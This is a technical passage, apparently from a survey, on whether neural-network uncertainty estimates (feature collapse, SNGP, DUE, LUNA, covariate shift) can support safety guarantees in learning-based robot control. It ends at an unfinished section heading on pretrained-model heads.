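A *calibration error* measures the difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, averaged over test inputs. As with conformal prediction, the probabilities can be correct on average even if the intervals for some inputs always miss the true value. Rescaling the variance on held-out data does not identify those inputs.

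Low regret on the wheel bandit is not evidence of valid intervals either, because any change that makes an algorithm explore more can lower its regret. In the 2024 VBLL paper, a linear model that ignores correlations between its weights had 37.8% regret at δ = 0.99, compared with 52.6% for the neural-linear model.

A larger variance can also be far too small for a guarantee. In the running example with 64 features, the confidence ellipsoid gives intervals about fourteen times as wide as the credible interval. The correction changes only the prior, so in that example it widens the credible interval by at most 0.3%. The correction also does not account for misspecification.

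A direct test would be to start from a known true function, generate many data sets from it, repeat the whole training procedure on each, and count the runs in which at least one interval misses the function. For bandits, the algorithm would have to choose its own inputs in every run. The test could show that a guarantee is false, but passing it would establish coverage only for the functions tested.

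## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

A head receives only the feature vector φ(x). Suppose two inputs, x and x′, have the same features but true values that differ by g. Each head then predicts the same value for both inputs, and that prediction is off by at least g/2 for one of them. The misspecification ε is therefore at least g/2, however much data the head has. Both inputs also get the same width, so the stated variance does not reflect this error.

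If only x appears in the training data, a well-fitted head is accurate at x but wrong by almost g at x′. In the running example with 64 features, the interval at x′ would have a half-width of 0.22 even if the true value were 1 away from the prediction.

Features that nearly coincide cause almost the same problem. If the two feature vectors are a distance r apart and the head has length at most S, the predictions differ by at most Sr, so at least one prediction has an error of at least (g − Sr)/2. The two widths differ by at most r/√λ.

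### Why training merges inputs

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, describe how a network can map unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones, which is called *feature collapse*. Training rewards features only for predicting the training outcomes. For example, a network that learns braking distances from data recorded on dry roads has no reason to use the rain sensor. It can give a wet road the same features as a dry one, and the interval on the wet road is then just as narrow.

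Some training objectives push the features of different inputs together. *Deep kernel learning* trains a network jointly with a Gaussian process on its features, and its objective includes the term log det(K + σ²I), where K holds the similarity of every pair of training inputs. Once the model fits the outcomes, the rest of the objective hardly changes, so training keeps reducing this term by making inputs more similar. With two training inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, the term falls from 0.02 at similarity 0 to −3.9 at similarity 1. Unfamiliar inputs do not appear in K, so nothing in the objective keeps them apart from the familiar ones.

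### Confidence far from the data

Features can also grow without limit far from the data. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) is piecewise linear, so as we scale up an input, its features eventually grow in proportion. For example, with the single feature max(0, x), a true weight of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 10,000 observations spread evenly between −1 and 1, the 95% credible interval is about 1 ± 0.005 at x = 1 and 1,000 ± 5 at x = 1,000. The relative precision is the same at both points, although the data provide no evidence that the function is still linear at 1,000.

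In an ordinary ReLU classifier, this growth pushes the probability of the predicted class, the *confidence*, towards 100%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a distribution over only the head's weights keeps it below 100% when there are two classes. If the head has mean m and covariance Σ, the confidence is approximately

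s(|m·φ| / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀΣφ)), with s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Far from the data, the numerator and the square root both grow in proportion to the distance. Their ratio therefore levels off, and the limiting confidence is at most

s(‖m‖ / √(πv/8))

where v is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

This bound can be very close to 100%. If m has length 5, v must be at least 13 for the bound to be as low as 90%, and at v = 0.01 the bound is within one part in 10³⁴ of 100%. More data generally weaken the guarantee because v usually falls as data accumulate.

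The experiments used noise images with hugely magnified pixel values. On four two-class problems, average confidence on these images was 99% to 100% for ordinary networks and 51% to 68% for versions with uncertainty only in the last layer. On ten classes of handwritten digits, the last-layer version's confidence was still 99.9%, compared with 56% for a version with uncertainty in all layers. On everyday objects, the last-layer version's confidence was 17% and the all-layer version's was 62%. Kristiadi and colleagues had tuned the prior variance on noise images, so these tests were easier than tests on unforeseen inputs would be.

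Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) explain the remaining overconfidence in a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. With finitely many features, the variance grows only with the square of the distance from the data, so the standard deviation grows no faster than the prediction. They fix this by adding infinitely many ReLU features that switch on at ever greater distances. For a one-dimensional input x, with the data centred at zero, these features add a variance of c|x|³/3, where c is a constant the user chooses. For inputs with several coordinates, the method averages this expression over the coordinates.

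If the inputs are suitably scaled, the added variance is negligible near the data, so the method can add it to a trained model without changing the predictions. Far from the data, the added variance makes the standard deviation grow faster than the prediction. The paper proves, under the usual approximations for such classifiers, that the confidence falls to 1/C for C classes. The table shows a two-class example in which m·φ = 5x, the original variance is x² and c = 0.01.

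| Distance x | Confidence, finite features | Confidence, infinite features added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 97.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.97% | 60.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 53.4% |

A larger c lowers confidence sooner but also affects inputs near the data. Pixel values are bounded, so an unfamiliar photograph is never far from the data in this sense. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore also add such features to the hidden layers. This helps only if those layers do not map the photograph close to the training images.

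### Features that preserve distance

A more direct remedy for collapse is to make the network keep different inputs apart. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) does this with the *spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process* (SNGP). SNGP requires *residual* layers, which add a correction q(x) to their input x. After every training step, it rescales the weight matrices to limit how much they can stretch any vector.

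Suppose each layer's correction changes by at most α times the distance between two inputs, with α below 1. Each layer then multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. After k layers, the distance between the features is between (1 − α)ᵏ and (1 + α)ᵏ times the original distance. For 12 layers, the bounds are as follows:

| α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
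|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |

If the true function changes by at most M per unit of distance, two inputs whose features are r apart after k layers have true values at most Mr/(1 − α)ᵏ apart. This bound rules out exact collapse, where different inputs have identical features. But with M = 1, r = 0.01, α = 0.5 and k = 12, it still allows the true values to differ by about 41, so the guarantee is useful only when α is small. A small α limits what the network can learn, because each layer can change its input only slightly.

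Practical networks don't meet the condition. Van Amersfoort and colleagues allow each weight matrix a stretching factor of 3, the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy, but the lower bound requires α below 1. Their network maps images with 3,072 pixel values to 640 features. No map between spaces of those dimensions can preserve all distances to within fixed factors unless the images are restricted to a family that varies in far fewer ways. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that reduce image resolution do not preserve distance, and that the uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct.

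SNGP also changes the head. It passes the learned features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random weights, then fits a Bayesian linear head. Inputs far from the data in feature space now get cosine features unlike those of any training input, and therefore wide intervals. But because the number of features is finite, enough data can make the intervals narrow even in regions without data. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, the interval inside a gap in the data was wide after 1,000 observations, but after a million it was as narrow as where there were data. If realizability held, the narrow interval would be correct, since data on both sides of the gap would determine the weights that apply inside it.

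*Deterministic uncertainty estimation* (DUE) keeps the distance-preserving network but uses a Gaussian process that compares each input with a few representative points. Its uncertainty stays large in gaps in the training data, no matter how much data there is elsewhere. However, the model does not have a finite list of features, so bounds that depend on the number of features, d, do not apply to it.

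The theoretical case for distance awareness concerns classification. Liu and colleagues assume that anything may be true outside the training domain and look for the prediction with the best worst-case score. That prediction follows the model inside the domain and gives all classes equal probability outside it, which requires knowing how far an input is from the data. A longer version of the paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), notes that this rule is conservative. A pickup truck may be unlike the trucks in a classifier's training data, but "truck" is still a sensible answer.

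### Do distance-preserving networks work in practice?

The tests measure how well a classifier's uncertainty separates images in CIFAR-10, the set of everyday objects it was trained on, from other images. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 1, but they are different measures, so they can't be compared with each other. Only the AUROC has a fixed chance level, 0.5.

| Method | House numbers, precision–recall score (Liu and colleagues) | Other object classes, precision–recall score (Liu and colleagues) | House numbers, AUROC (van Amersfoort and colleagues) |
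|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.932 |
| Weight rescaling only | 0.974 | 0.859 | not tested |
| New head only | 0.976 | 0.887 | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.940 |
| DUE | not tested | not tested | 0.958 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.967 |

The two parts of SNGP worked better together than separately. But in tests by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP's advantage over an ordinary network was no larger than the variation between runs.

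They also report that deep kernel learning without distance preservation had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, although its accuracy on familiar images was 94%. With distance preservation, the AUROC was 0.96. But the two versions also used different architectures, and an ordinary network with the better architecture scored 0.93, so much of the difference may not come from preserving distance.

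DUE also did well in a regression test on about 750 medical cases, in which the model predicts a treatment's effect and leaves 10% of cases to an expert. Its typical error on the remaining cases was 0.91 when it deferred cases at random and 0.48 when it deferred those with the largest uncertainty. For an ensemble of five networks, the errors were 1.14 and 0.76.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) found no strong correlation between how strongly methods enforce distance preservation and either their calibration or their detection of unfamiliar inputs. This casts doubt on whether preserving distance is what improves the uncertainty estimates, since stronger enforcement should then improve them further. Under gradually increasing shifts, many of these methods were also considerably worse calibrated than scalable Bayesian methods. A suggested explanation is that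 the networks preserve Euclidean distance, which can change more when a photograph of a road is moved sideways by a few pixels than when a small obstacle is added to the road.

A 2026 survey by Gillis and Trappenberg is more favourable. It places DUE and two similar methods in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than ensembles. This rating of the literature is qualitative, and the original experiments used networks such as the 2018 language model BERT, which are far smaller than today's. The proof also doesn't directly apply to transformers, the architecture of current language models, because their attention layers can amplify small differences without limit as inputs grow, even if every weight matrix is small.

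### Features that allow disagreement

Another remedy is to train features on which different heads can disagree where data are scarce. The squared width can be written as

φᵀV⁻¹φ = maxᵥ (v·φ)² / (λ‖v‖² + Σₛ(v·φₛ)²)

where v is a change to the head's weights. An interval is therefore wide only if some v changes the prediction at the new input a lot while hardly changing the predictions at the training inputs. If the features allow no such v, the head cannot express uncertainty there.

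Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, show that when neural-linear models are trained in the ordinary way, the usual penalty on large weights discourages such features, and that without the penalty they appear only by chance. In one example, two models had almost the same likelihood on test data, but only one was uncertain inside a gap in the training data. Choosing the model with the best validation score is therefore not a reliable way to get that uncertainty.

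The LUNA method trains several temporary heads on shared features. Each head has to fit the data, and a penalty discourages the heads' predictions from responding to input changes in the same way. LUNA then discards these heads and fits a Bayesian linear head on the frozen features.

Thakur and colleagues tested it on gap versions of the UCI data sets. The table shows how much larger the average uncertainty was inside the gap than outside it.

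| Data set and variable with the gap | Ordinary neural-linear | SNGP | LUNA | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht, speed | 24% | 38% | 59% | 27% |
| Concrete, cement | −6% | −6% | 56% | 121% |
| Concrete, superplasticizer | 5% | −3% | 416% | 163% |
| Boston, rooms | −7% | −11% | −11% | −6% |
| Boston, lower-status share | −6% | −6% | 29% | 19% |
| Boston, pupil–teacher ratio | −4% | −7% | 61% | 40% |

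The uncertainty of LUNA and the ensemble was clearly higher inside the gap on five of the six tests. LUNA's results varied a lot between runs, and its typical error inside the superplasticizer gap was 10.1, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary model. No theorem guarantees that its intervals contain the truth. The penalty acts only at the training inputs, so it encourages disagreement elsewhere but doesn't ensure it.

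### When familiar inputs become more common

Errors can also grow without any collapse if the mix of familiar inputs changes. Suppose the best head has an error of 0.01 on every input, so ε is 0.01. Another head is exact on 99% of the training inputs and has an error of just under 0.1 on the remaining 1%, which are night-time scenes. Its mean squared error is just under 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, slightly below the best head's, so it is the better least-squares fit even with unlimited data. If a system using this head then operates only at night, its typical error is almost ten times ε.

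Night-time scenes have become 100 times as frequent. The *density ratio* C is the largest such factor over all inputs. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the mean squared error of least squares after the shift is at most of order

C·ε² + C·log(N/δ)/n

for N candidate functions and n observations. They also construct cases like the one above, in which the error comes arbitrarily close to Cε² with unlimited data. For a linear head with evenly spread observations, the factor √d limits the damage, to a bias of about 8ε with 64 features however large C is. The density ratio also affects conformal intervals, since an interval that misses 5% of the time before the shift may miss every time if C is 20.

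Their alternative, *disagreement-based regression*, compares candidate functions in pairs and counts only the inputs on which the two predictions differ by at least 3ε. In the example, the two heads differ by only 0.01 in daytime, so the method ignores those inputs. At night they differ by almost 0.09, so those inputs count, and the best head has the lower error on them. With unlimited data, the mean squared error after the shift is at most 17ε², whatever C is. In the example, this means a typical error of at most 0.041, compared with 0.1 for least squares.

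The method does not appear computationally tractable, and the proof covers only finite lists of candidate functions. It also requires C to be finite, which excludes inputs that never occur in training. If features have collapsed, ε is already at least g/2, and the method cannot reduce it.

In decision processes, the method removes the factor √C from the effect of misspecification if the data cover all the states and actions that the candidate policies reach. Amortila and colleagues point out that earlier lower bounds make amplification unavoidable if the data cover only the feature directions, which are all that V records.

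### Freezing or fine-tuning under shift

Engineers can adapt a pretrained network to a new task by freezing its features and fitting only the head, or by fine-tuning all the weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two on ten data sets in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). On average, fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on data like the training data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. They found that frozen features can do better when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

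Suppose the pretrained feature is φ = x₁ + x₂ and the true function is 2φ, but the new training data contain only the input (1, 0). With the feature frozen, the head learns θ = 2 and correctly predicts 2 for the unseen input (0, 1). Fine-tuning from θ = 0 in very small steps changes both the head and the weight on x₁, until θ is 1.25 and that weight is 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in the training data, so the prediction for (0, 1) is only 1.25.

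Freezing also preserves defects in the features. If the pretrained weight on x₂ had been −1, the prediction for (0, 1) would be −2 with freezing and −1.25 with fine-tuning, both far from the true value of 2.

Kumar and colleagues recommend fitting the head first, then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, the head then starts at 2, the error is already zero, and fine-tuning changes nothing. On their data sets, this method was 1 point more accurate than fine-tuning alone on familiar data and 10 points more accurate on shifted data. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) found that the first stage also makes the head's weight vector much longer. The longer vector reduces later changes in the features but can harm calibration. Rescaling the outputs can correct the calibration.

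Freezing also works better if the features retain more than the original task needed. Thakur and colleagues trained features on a one-dimensional function with a gap in the data, froze them, and refitted the head on data from inside the gap, where the function varied in unexpected ways. LUNA's features gave more accurate predictions than those of SNGP or ordinary neural-linear training, whatever the number of features. Adding features did not solve the problem for the other two methods.

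## Can these models certify the safety of a controlled system?

Lew and colleagues proved that a robot can learn its own dynamics with frozen neural features and, with a chosen probability, never break a safety constraint during a task. The proof assumes that some linear head on those features reproduces the true dynamics exactly at every state and action. No head can do this in their main simulation, but the measured success rate still reached the chosen 90%.

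### Training the features and the prior

The robot's model is ALPaCA, which Harrison and colleagues designed for cases where data from many related systems are available. A robot that carries unknown payloads is an example, because each payload gives it different dynamics. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick a recorded system and a number t at random.
2. Fit the head to t observations from that system by Bayesian linear regression.
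3. Predict the next observation and score the prediction.
4. Adjust the feature network and the mean and covariance of the head's prior by gradient descent to improve the score.

For one output, training minimises

log(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ) + (y − θ̂·φ)² / (σ²(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ))

The first term penalises wide intervals, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the stated variance. Because the gradient passes through the regression, the features become useful for learning from few observations. On the real robot, only the head changes. The score is an average over recorded systems and inputs, so training does not force the features to fit any system exactly.

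*ALPaCA vs. GP-based Prior Learning* (Wu, 2020) shows that ALPaCA is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel on the learned features. More flexible kernels predicted better in Wu's tests but took more computation. According to Lew and colleagues, the confidence bounds for such kernels are usually so loose that experimenters replace them with smaller values chosen by hand.

### The assumptions and the theorem

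Lew and colleagues write the robot's motion as

x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u) + noise

where h is a known physical model and g an unknown correction that depends on the payload. Each of the n state coordinates has its own head, which predicts that coordinate of g. The theorem rests on two assumptions about training:

- **Exact fit.** For every payload and every coordinate, some head reproduces g at all allowed states and controls.
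- **A wide enough prior.** For a payload drawn at random from the training distribution, the true head for each coordinate lies in the prior's credible ellipsoid with probability at least 1 − δ/(2n).

The noise must be sub-Gaussian with a known scale σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true heads for all coordinates then stay inside their confidence ellipsoids at all times. The radius for each coordinate is

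β = σ·[√(2 log(2n/δ) + log(det V / det V₀)) + √(r·q)]

Here σ²V₀⁻¹ is the prior covariance, and q is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability δ/(2n). The factor r is the largest eigenvalue of V₀ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of V. The first square root also appears in the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. The second square root replaces their term √λ·S, so the user can rely on the learned prior instead of supplying an upper limit on the norm of the head's weight vector.

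For a robot with six state coordinates, 32 features per coordinate, δ = 0.1 and r = 1, the two terms start at 3.1σ and 7.4σ, so β starts at about 10.5σ. But r can be much larger if the prior is far wider in some directions than in others. With r = 100, the second term would start at 74σ. Lew and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps r low, and in their simulations the robot then reached its goal sooner.

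A result by Wu suggests a simpler remedy, which is to transform the features linearly so that V₀ = I. This works for any prior and doesn't change the predictions. Data can only add to V, so r never exceeds 1 in the new coordinates.

The probability 1 − δ is taken over both the random choice of payload and the noise. With δ = 0.1, up to 5% of payloads may have true heads outside the prior's ellipsoids. The theorem gives no guarantee for those payloads, however often the robot carries them, or for payloads outside the training distribution.

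### From the confidence set to a safe plan

The method checks a planned sequence of controls against every head in the confidence sets and every possible noise sequence. The states that these combinations can reach at each step form a *tube* around the planned trajectory. The planner accepts the plan only if the whole tube avoids obstacles and respects limits such as the maximum speed, so the noise must be bounded.

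Each trajectory in the tube uses the same heads from start to finish, since the payload does not change. This makes the tube narrower than it would be if the worst-case head could change at every step.

If the confidence sets contain the true heads, the real trajectory stays inside every tube, and every accepted plan is safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sets contain the true heads at all times, so the robot is safe for the whole task, however long it takes. A separate guarantee for each step would be much weaker, because the risk of failure accumulates over the steps.

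At first, the tube is often too wide for any safe route to the goal. The robot therefore starts in a safe region where a known backup controller can keep it indefinitely, whatever the payload, and proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a safe plan that reaches the goal, and follows the plan if one exists.
2. Otherwise, it plans a safe trip that ends back in the starting region. The planner favours trips with large values of ½ log(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), which measures how much an observation would reveal about the heads.
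3. It updates the heads with the new data and returns to step 1.

If obstacles block every route, the robot keeps exploring near the start and remains safe with the same probability. Lew and colleagues also argue that a safe exploration plan always exists, because the robot can run the backup controller for one step. This argument has a small gap, because the backup controller works for every real payload but the tube also includes heads that match no payload. The planner might therefore reject the backup step, even though running it would still be safe.

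Exact tubes are hard to compute for neural features. Lew and colleagues approximate them by simulating up to 2,500 random combinations of heads and noise and taking the convex hull of the resulting states. The approximation becomes exact as the number of samples grows, but it carries no guarantee for a finite number.

The shortfall can be large. Among 2,500 random points on the surface of a 32-dimensional ball, the farthest in a given direction typically reaches less than 60% of the way to the edge. For obstacles, the program restores some margin by enclosing the samples in a box and the box in an ellipsoid. The safety theorem still applies only to exact tubes, not to the program used in the experiments.

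### Simulations

The main simulation modelled a space robot moving in a plane with an unknown payload. The combined mass was between 25 and 60 kg, and the inertia and centre of mass also varied. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without violating any constraint. The table gives success rates over 250 random problems per setting.

| Method | Promised success rate | Low noise | High noise |
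|---|---|---|---|
| Learned features, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Learned features, δ = 0.2 | 80% | 93.6% | 89.6% |
| Learned features, δ = 0.5 | 50% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| 128 random features, δ = 0.1 | 90% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Learned features, uncertainty about the heads ignored | none | 19.6% | 37.2% |

With learned features, the robot usually made two or three exploration trips before heading for the goal. The success rates for δ = 0.1 have a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the true rate behind the 90.0% result could also be slightly below the promised rate. With low noise, the success rate hardly depended on δ. Lew and colleagues suspect that most of those failures came from the approximate tubes.

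With the random features, the robot avoided the obstacles in only 84% of runs, although the planner had accepted every plan as safe. Lew and colleagues had calibrated the prior for these features, and they attribute the low success rate to substantial violations of the exact-fit assumption.

The exact-fit assumption is also false for the learned features, though only slightly. In the simulator's equations, each unknown correction is a weighted sum of four functions: the two thrust components, the torque and the square of the angular velocity. The learned features are combinations of tanh units, so any finite combination of them is bounded. Such a combination cannot equal a term proportional to thrust, even over a limited range. Both are analytic, so if they agreed on that range they would agree everywhere, which is impossible because the thrust term is unbounded.

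The success rates suggest that the approximation error was too small to matter here. Still, four handwritten features would have made the assumption exactly true and reduced the second term of β from 7.4σ to 3.7σ. Learned features are more useful when the equations are unknown.

A second simulation used a robot arm with three joints and 64 features per coordinate. The planner used the theoretical value of β, unlike many neural bandit experiments, which explore far less than their theorems require. With both a light arm and a heavy arm, the planner explored first and then reached the goal without violating constraints. A planner that ignored uncertainty about the heads violated the constraints.

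The light arm's links weighed 1.85 kg each, and Lew and colleagues note that an even lighter arm would have left the starting region within a second. The theorem requires the backup controller to work for every system in the training distribution. It does not seem to have done so, because the training range went down to 1.75 kg.

### Hardware tests

The hardware was a robot of about 16 kg that floats on air bearings over a granite table and steers with eight small gas thrusters. Lew and colleagues trained the model's features entirely in simulation. In the run they describe in detail, the robot first explored with almost no thrust, which revealed the tilt of the table. It then made two trips with larger forces to learn its inertia before reaching the goal without violating any constraint. A planner that ignored uncertainty about the heads hit obstacles.

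The robot also succeeded with other obstacle layouts and after grasping a payload. Lew and colleagues give no success rate for the hardware, so these tests don't show whether the 90% guarantee held. Sometimes the robot failed to reach the goal because the heads adapted wrongly to noisy measurements and to differences between the simulator and reality. At other times, the optimizer found no plan or the gas tanks were nearly empty. In all these cases, the robot kept exploring safely near the start. The robot also violates the theorem's assumption of fixed dynamics because it gets lighter as it uses gas.

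### Can validation data confirm the assumptions?

Lew and colleagues state that engineers can check both assumptions on validation data before deployment. This is reasonable for the assumption about the prior, because it limits how often a payload has a true head outside the prior's ellipsoids. With δ = 0.1, this may happen for at most 5% of payloads. If 59 new payloads drawn at random all pass, the share that would fail is below 5% with 95% confidence. Each test needs enough data to determine the payload's true heads.

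A 10% chance of failure is too high for most safety-critical uses. Reducing δ from 10% to one in a million raises the initial β in the formula only from about 10.5σ to about 15σ, but confirming the prior at that level would take about 6 million payloads.

Validation on held-out data cannot confirm an exact fit, because it can bound how often large errors occur but not how large they can be. Tests in a simulator also miss effects that the simulator omits, such as unexpected friction.

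In an appendix, Lew and colleagues consider a model with an error of up to ε at each observation. They prove that, for ordinary ridge regression, this error increases the confidence radius by at most ε√t after t observations, as in the earlier bound for a known approximation error. They leave to future work how to extend the result to a learned prior, how the error affects the safety theorem, and how to find ε for a trained network.

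The extra term can matter even when ε is tiny. In the low-noise simulation, σ for the velocity coordinates is about 0.0003 metres per second. After 25 observations, a model error of 2σ, which is 0.3% of the speed limit, can add as much as 10σ to the radius, roughly equal to the initial radius. The tube must also allow for a new error of up to ε at every step.

### How errors compound

Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and true states after k steps. If each step stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor L, and the model adds a new error of at most ε, then

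eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

and, starting from a known state,

eₖ ≤ ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1, the bound is kε. For L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.57 after 20 steps, or 57 times the error of a single step. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01 and other values of L.

| Growth factor L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 1,400 |
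| 1.5 | 0.13 | 66 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

If L is below 1, the bound never exceeds ε/(1 − L). A feedback controller that steers the system back towards the planned trajectory can bring L below 1. Measuring the state and replanning also helps, because errors then compound only until the next measurement.

The bound can be far too pessimistic if L comes from a poor choice of units. The simulated space robot takes three-second steps. Suppose the model's velocity error grows by 0.01 metres per second at each step, so that the position error after 20 steps is 5.7 metres. With positions in metres and velocities in metres per second, L is 3.3 and the bound is about 100 million metres. With positions in units of about 14 metres, L is 1.11 and the bound is about 9 metres. Lew and colleagues rejected an existing method based on growth factors because it would never have certified any route to the goal as safe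 for their systems.

Regret bounds can also grow exponentially with the number of steps. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study an agent whose surroundings react against it, such as a car merging into traffic where other drivers may refuse to yield. For T episodes of H steps, their regret bound is proportional to

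βᴴCᴴH^1.5·√(TΓ)

where Γ measures how hard the dynamics are to learn, and C depends on how strongly the dynamics, the model's uncertainty and both sides' policies respond to a change in the state. If the dynamics and both policies have growth factors of 1, C is at least 3.5. For H = 20, the bound then falls below the largest possible regret only after more than 10²² episodes, even with β and Γ equal to 1 and ignoring constants.

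Ganguly and colleagues also prove that total constraint violations grow more slowly than the number of episodes. This result still allows violations while the agent learns, whereas the theorem of Lew and colleagues limits the probability of any violation.

### Cancelling part of the unknown dynamics

Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, use the controls to remove part of the unknown dynamics. Their system is

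x′ = Ax + Bu + f(x) + noise, with f(x) = Wφ(x)

where A, B and the features φ are known and W is not. A car's motor can directly counteract the pull of a hill, for example, but a drone cannot push directly against a sideways wind without tilting first. The controller subtracts its estimate of the part of f that the controls can counteract. What remains is the noise, the estimation error in the cancelled part, and the part that the controls cannot reach. The planner treats all of this as a bounded disturbance to a linear system, for which safe tubes are much easier to compute.

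Sinha and colleagues prove that if a safe plan exists at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ, one exists at every later step and the system always satisfies its constraints. Their proof requires confidence sets that never grow. The confidence ellipsoids, whose radius comes from Lew and colleagues, can grow, so the controller adopts a new estimate only when its set has shrunk.

In a simple simulation where the controls could cancel the whole unknown force, the method tolerated forces more than twice as large as those a standard robust controller could handle. In a simulated car on a hilly road, the sum of squared accelerations was about 30% lower, partly because the car accelerated more gently at the start.

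Sinha and colleagues note that their confidence intervals scale poorly with the number of features. This rules out adding many random features, the usual way to reduce approximation error. They recommend learning a small set with ALPaCA, and their drone simulation uses only five. They then assume that the learned features are exact. For future work, they suggest tightening the constraints by an empirical estimate of the feature error, for example from bootstrapping. Bootstrapping resamples the recorded data, so it could miss large errors in regions without data.

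They did test the effect of a small bias on two estimators. The outcome was

y = 0.5·sin(4x₁) + 0.5·tanh(x₂) + noise

with noise between −0.4 and 0.4. *Set-membership estimation* keeps every pair of weights that is consistent with all the observations and the noise limits. When Sinha and colleagues added 0.05 to every measurement, this set first excluded the true weights and then, after 13 observations, became empty. Bayesian regression performed about as well as before, and they conclude that it is more robust.

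However, the test is easy for regression because the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Both features therefore average zero, and a constant bias has no systematic effect on their estimated weights. A bias that resembled one of the features would shift that feature's weight, and the interval would narrow around the wrong value. An empty set, unlike a plausible but wrong interval, at least proves that the assumptions are false.

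### Error balls and adapting every layer

Classical adaptive control offers a guarantee that does not need an exact fit. Sinha and colleagues describe how the difference between the desired and actual trajectories shrinks below a limit that depends on how well the features can represent the true dynamics. So the state ends up in a ball around the desired trajectory. The bound ε/(1 − L) is a simple example of the radius of such a ball.

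O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to drones in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*. They learned features of the aerodynamic forces from 12 minutes of flight data and adapted only the linear weights in flight. In winds of up to 43.6 km/h, the drone followed its path much more accurately than with standard adaptive controllers. They also prove that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound that depends on the remaining model error, the measurement noise and how fast the true weights change.

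If the ball's radius is known, a planner can keep the drone at least that far from obstacles once the initial error has decayed. Computing the radius requires a bound on the remaining model error along the flight, and the training loss does not provide one.

Adapting all the layers could reduce this error, but fitting the weights would then no longer be a linear regression. Lew and colleagues note that this makes guarantees difficult for methods that update a whole network by gradient descent. Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, obtains guarantees by assuming a nearly exact least-squares fit at every step. The controller refits all the weights to all past data, within a known bounded set that contains the true weights. It then chooses the control that would produce the desired output if the fitted model were correct.

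Li proves that the average squared tracking error approaches the noise variance, the lowest possible level. The theorem covers common deep networks, but it assumes a suitable control always exists and does not include safety constraints.

Convergence can be extremely slow. If the signals stay bounded and the noise has light tails, the bound on the average excess error after T steps falls like T^(−2/(p+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of adjustable weights. Halving this bound takes 64 times as many steps with 10 weights and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many with 100. Li's examples show that the regret rates for this controller cannot be improved in general.

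Li proves that the controller remains stable when the network cannot represent the true system exactly, if the discrepancy is small enough. The bound on the tracking error has one part that vanishes over time and another that depends on the discrepancy. As with Neural-Fly, computing the bound requires knowing the size of the discrepancy.

Ganguly and colleagues assume that the model's intervals contain the true dynamics at every state and action; they do not derive a limit on a trained network's error. They suggest that engineers can recalibrate the network's one-step predictions, but recalibration corrects only how often the intervals miss on average, so it does not guarantee that they hold at every state and action.

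## Do the guarantees carry over to heads on large pretrained models?

A head on a large pretrained model almost automatically satisfies one of the theory's conditions, that the features not depend on noise in the outcomes used to fit the head. As with sample splitting, the model learned its features from other data, and they stay fixed while the head is fitted. The condition can fail if the pretraining data included those outcomes, which is hard to rule out for public benchmarks. The other conditions are harder to meet. The model supplies thousands of features, and they were not trained for the head's task, so there is no particular reason to expect that any head can fit the truth exactly.

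### A regret bound for 4,096 features

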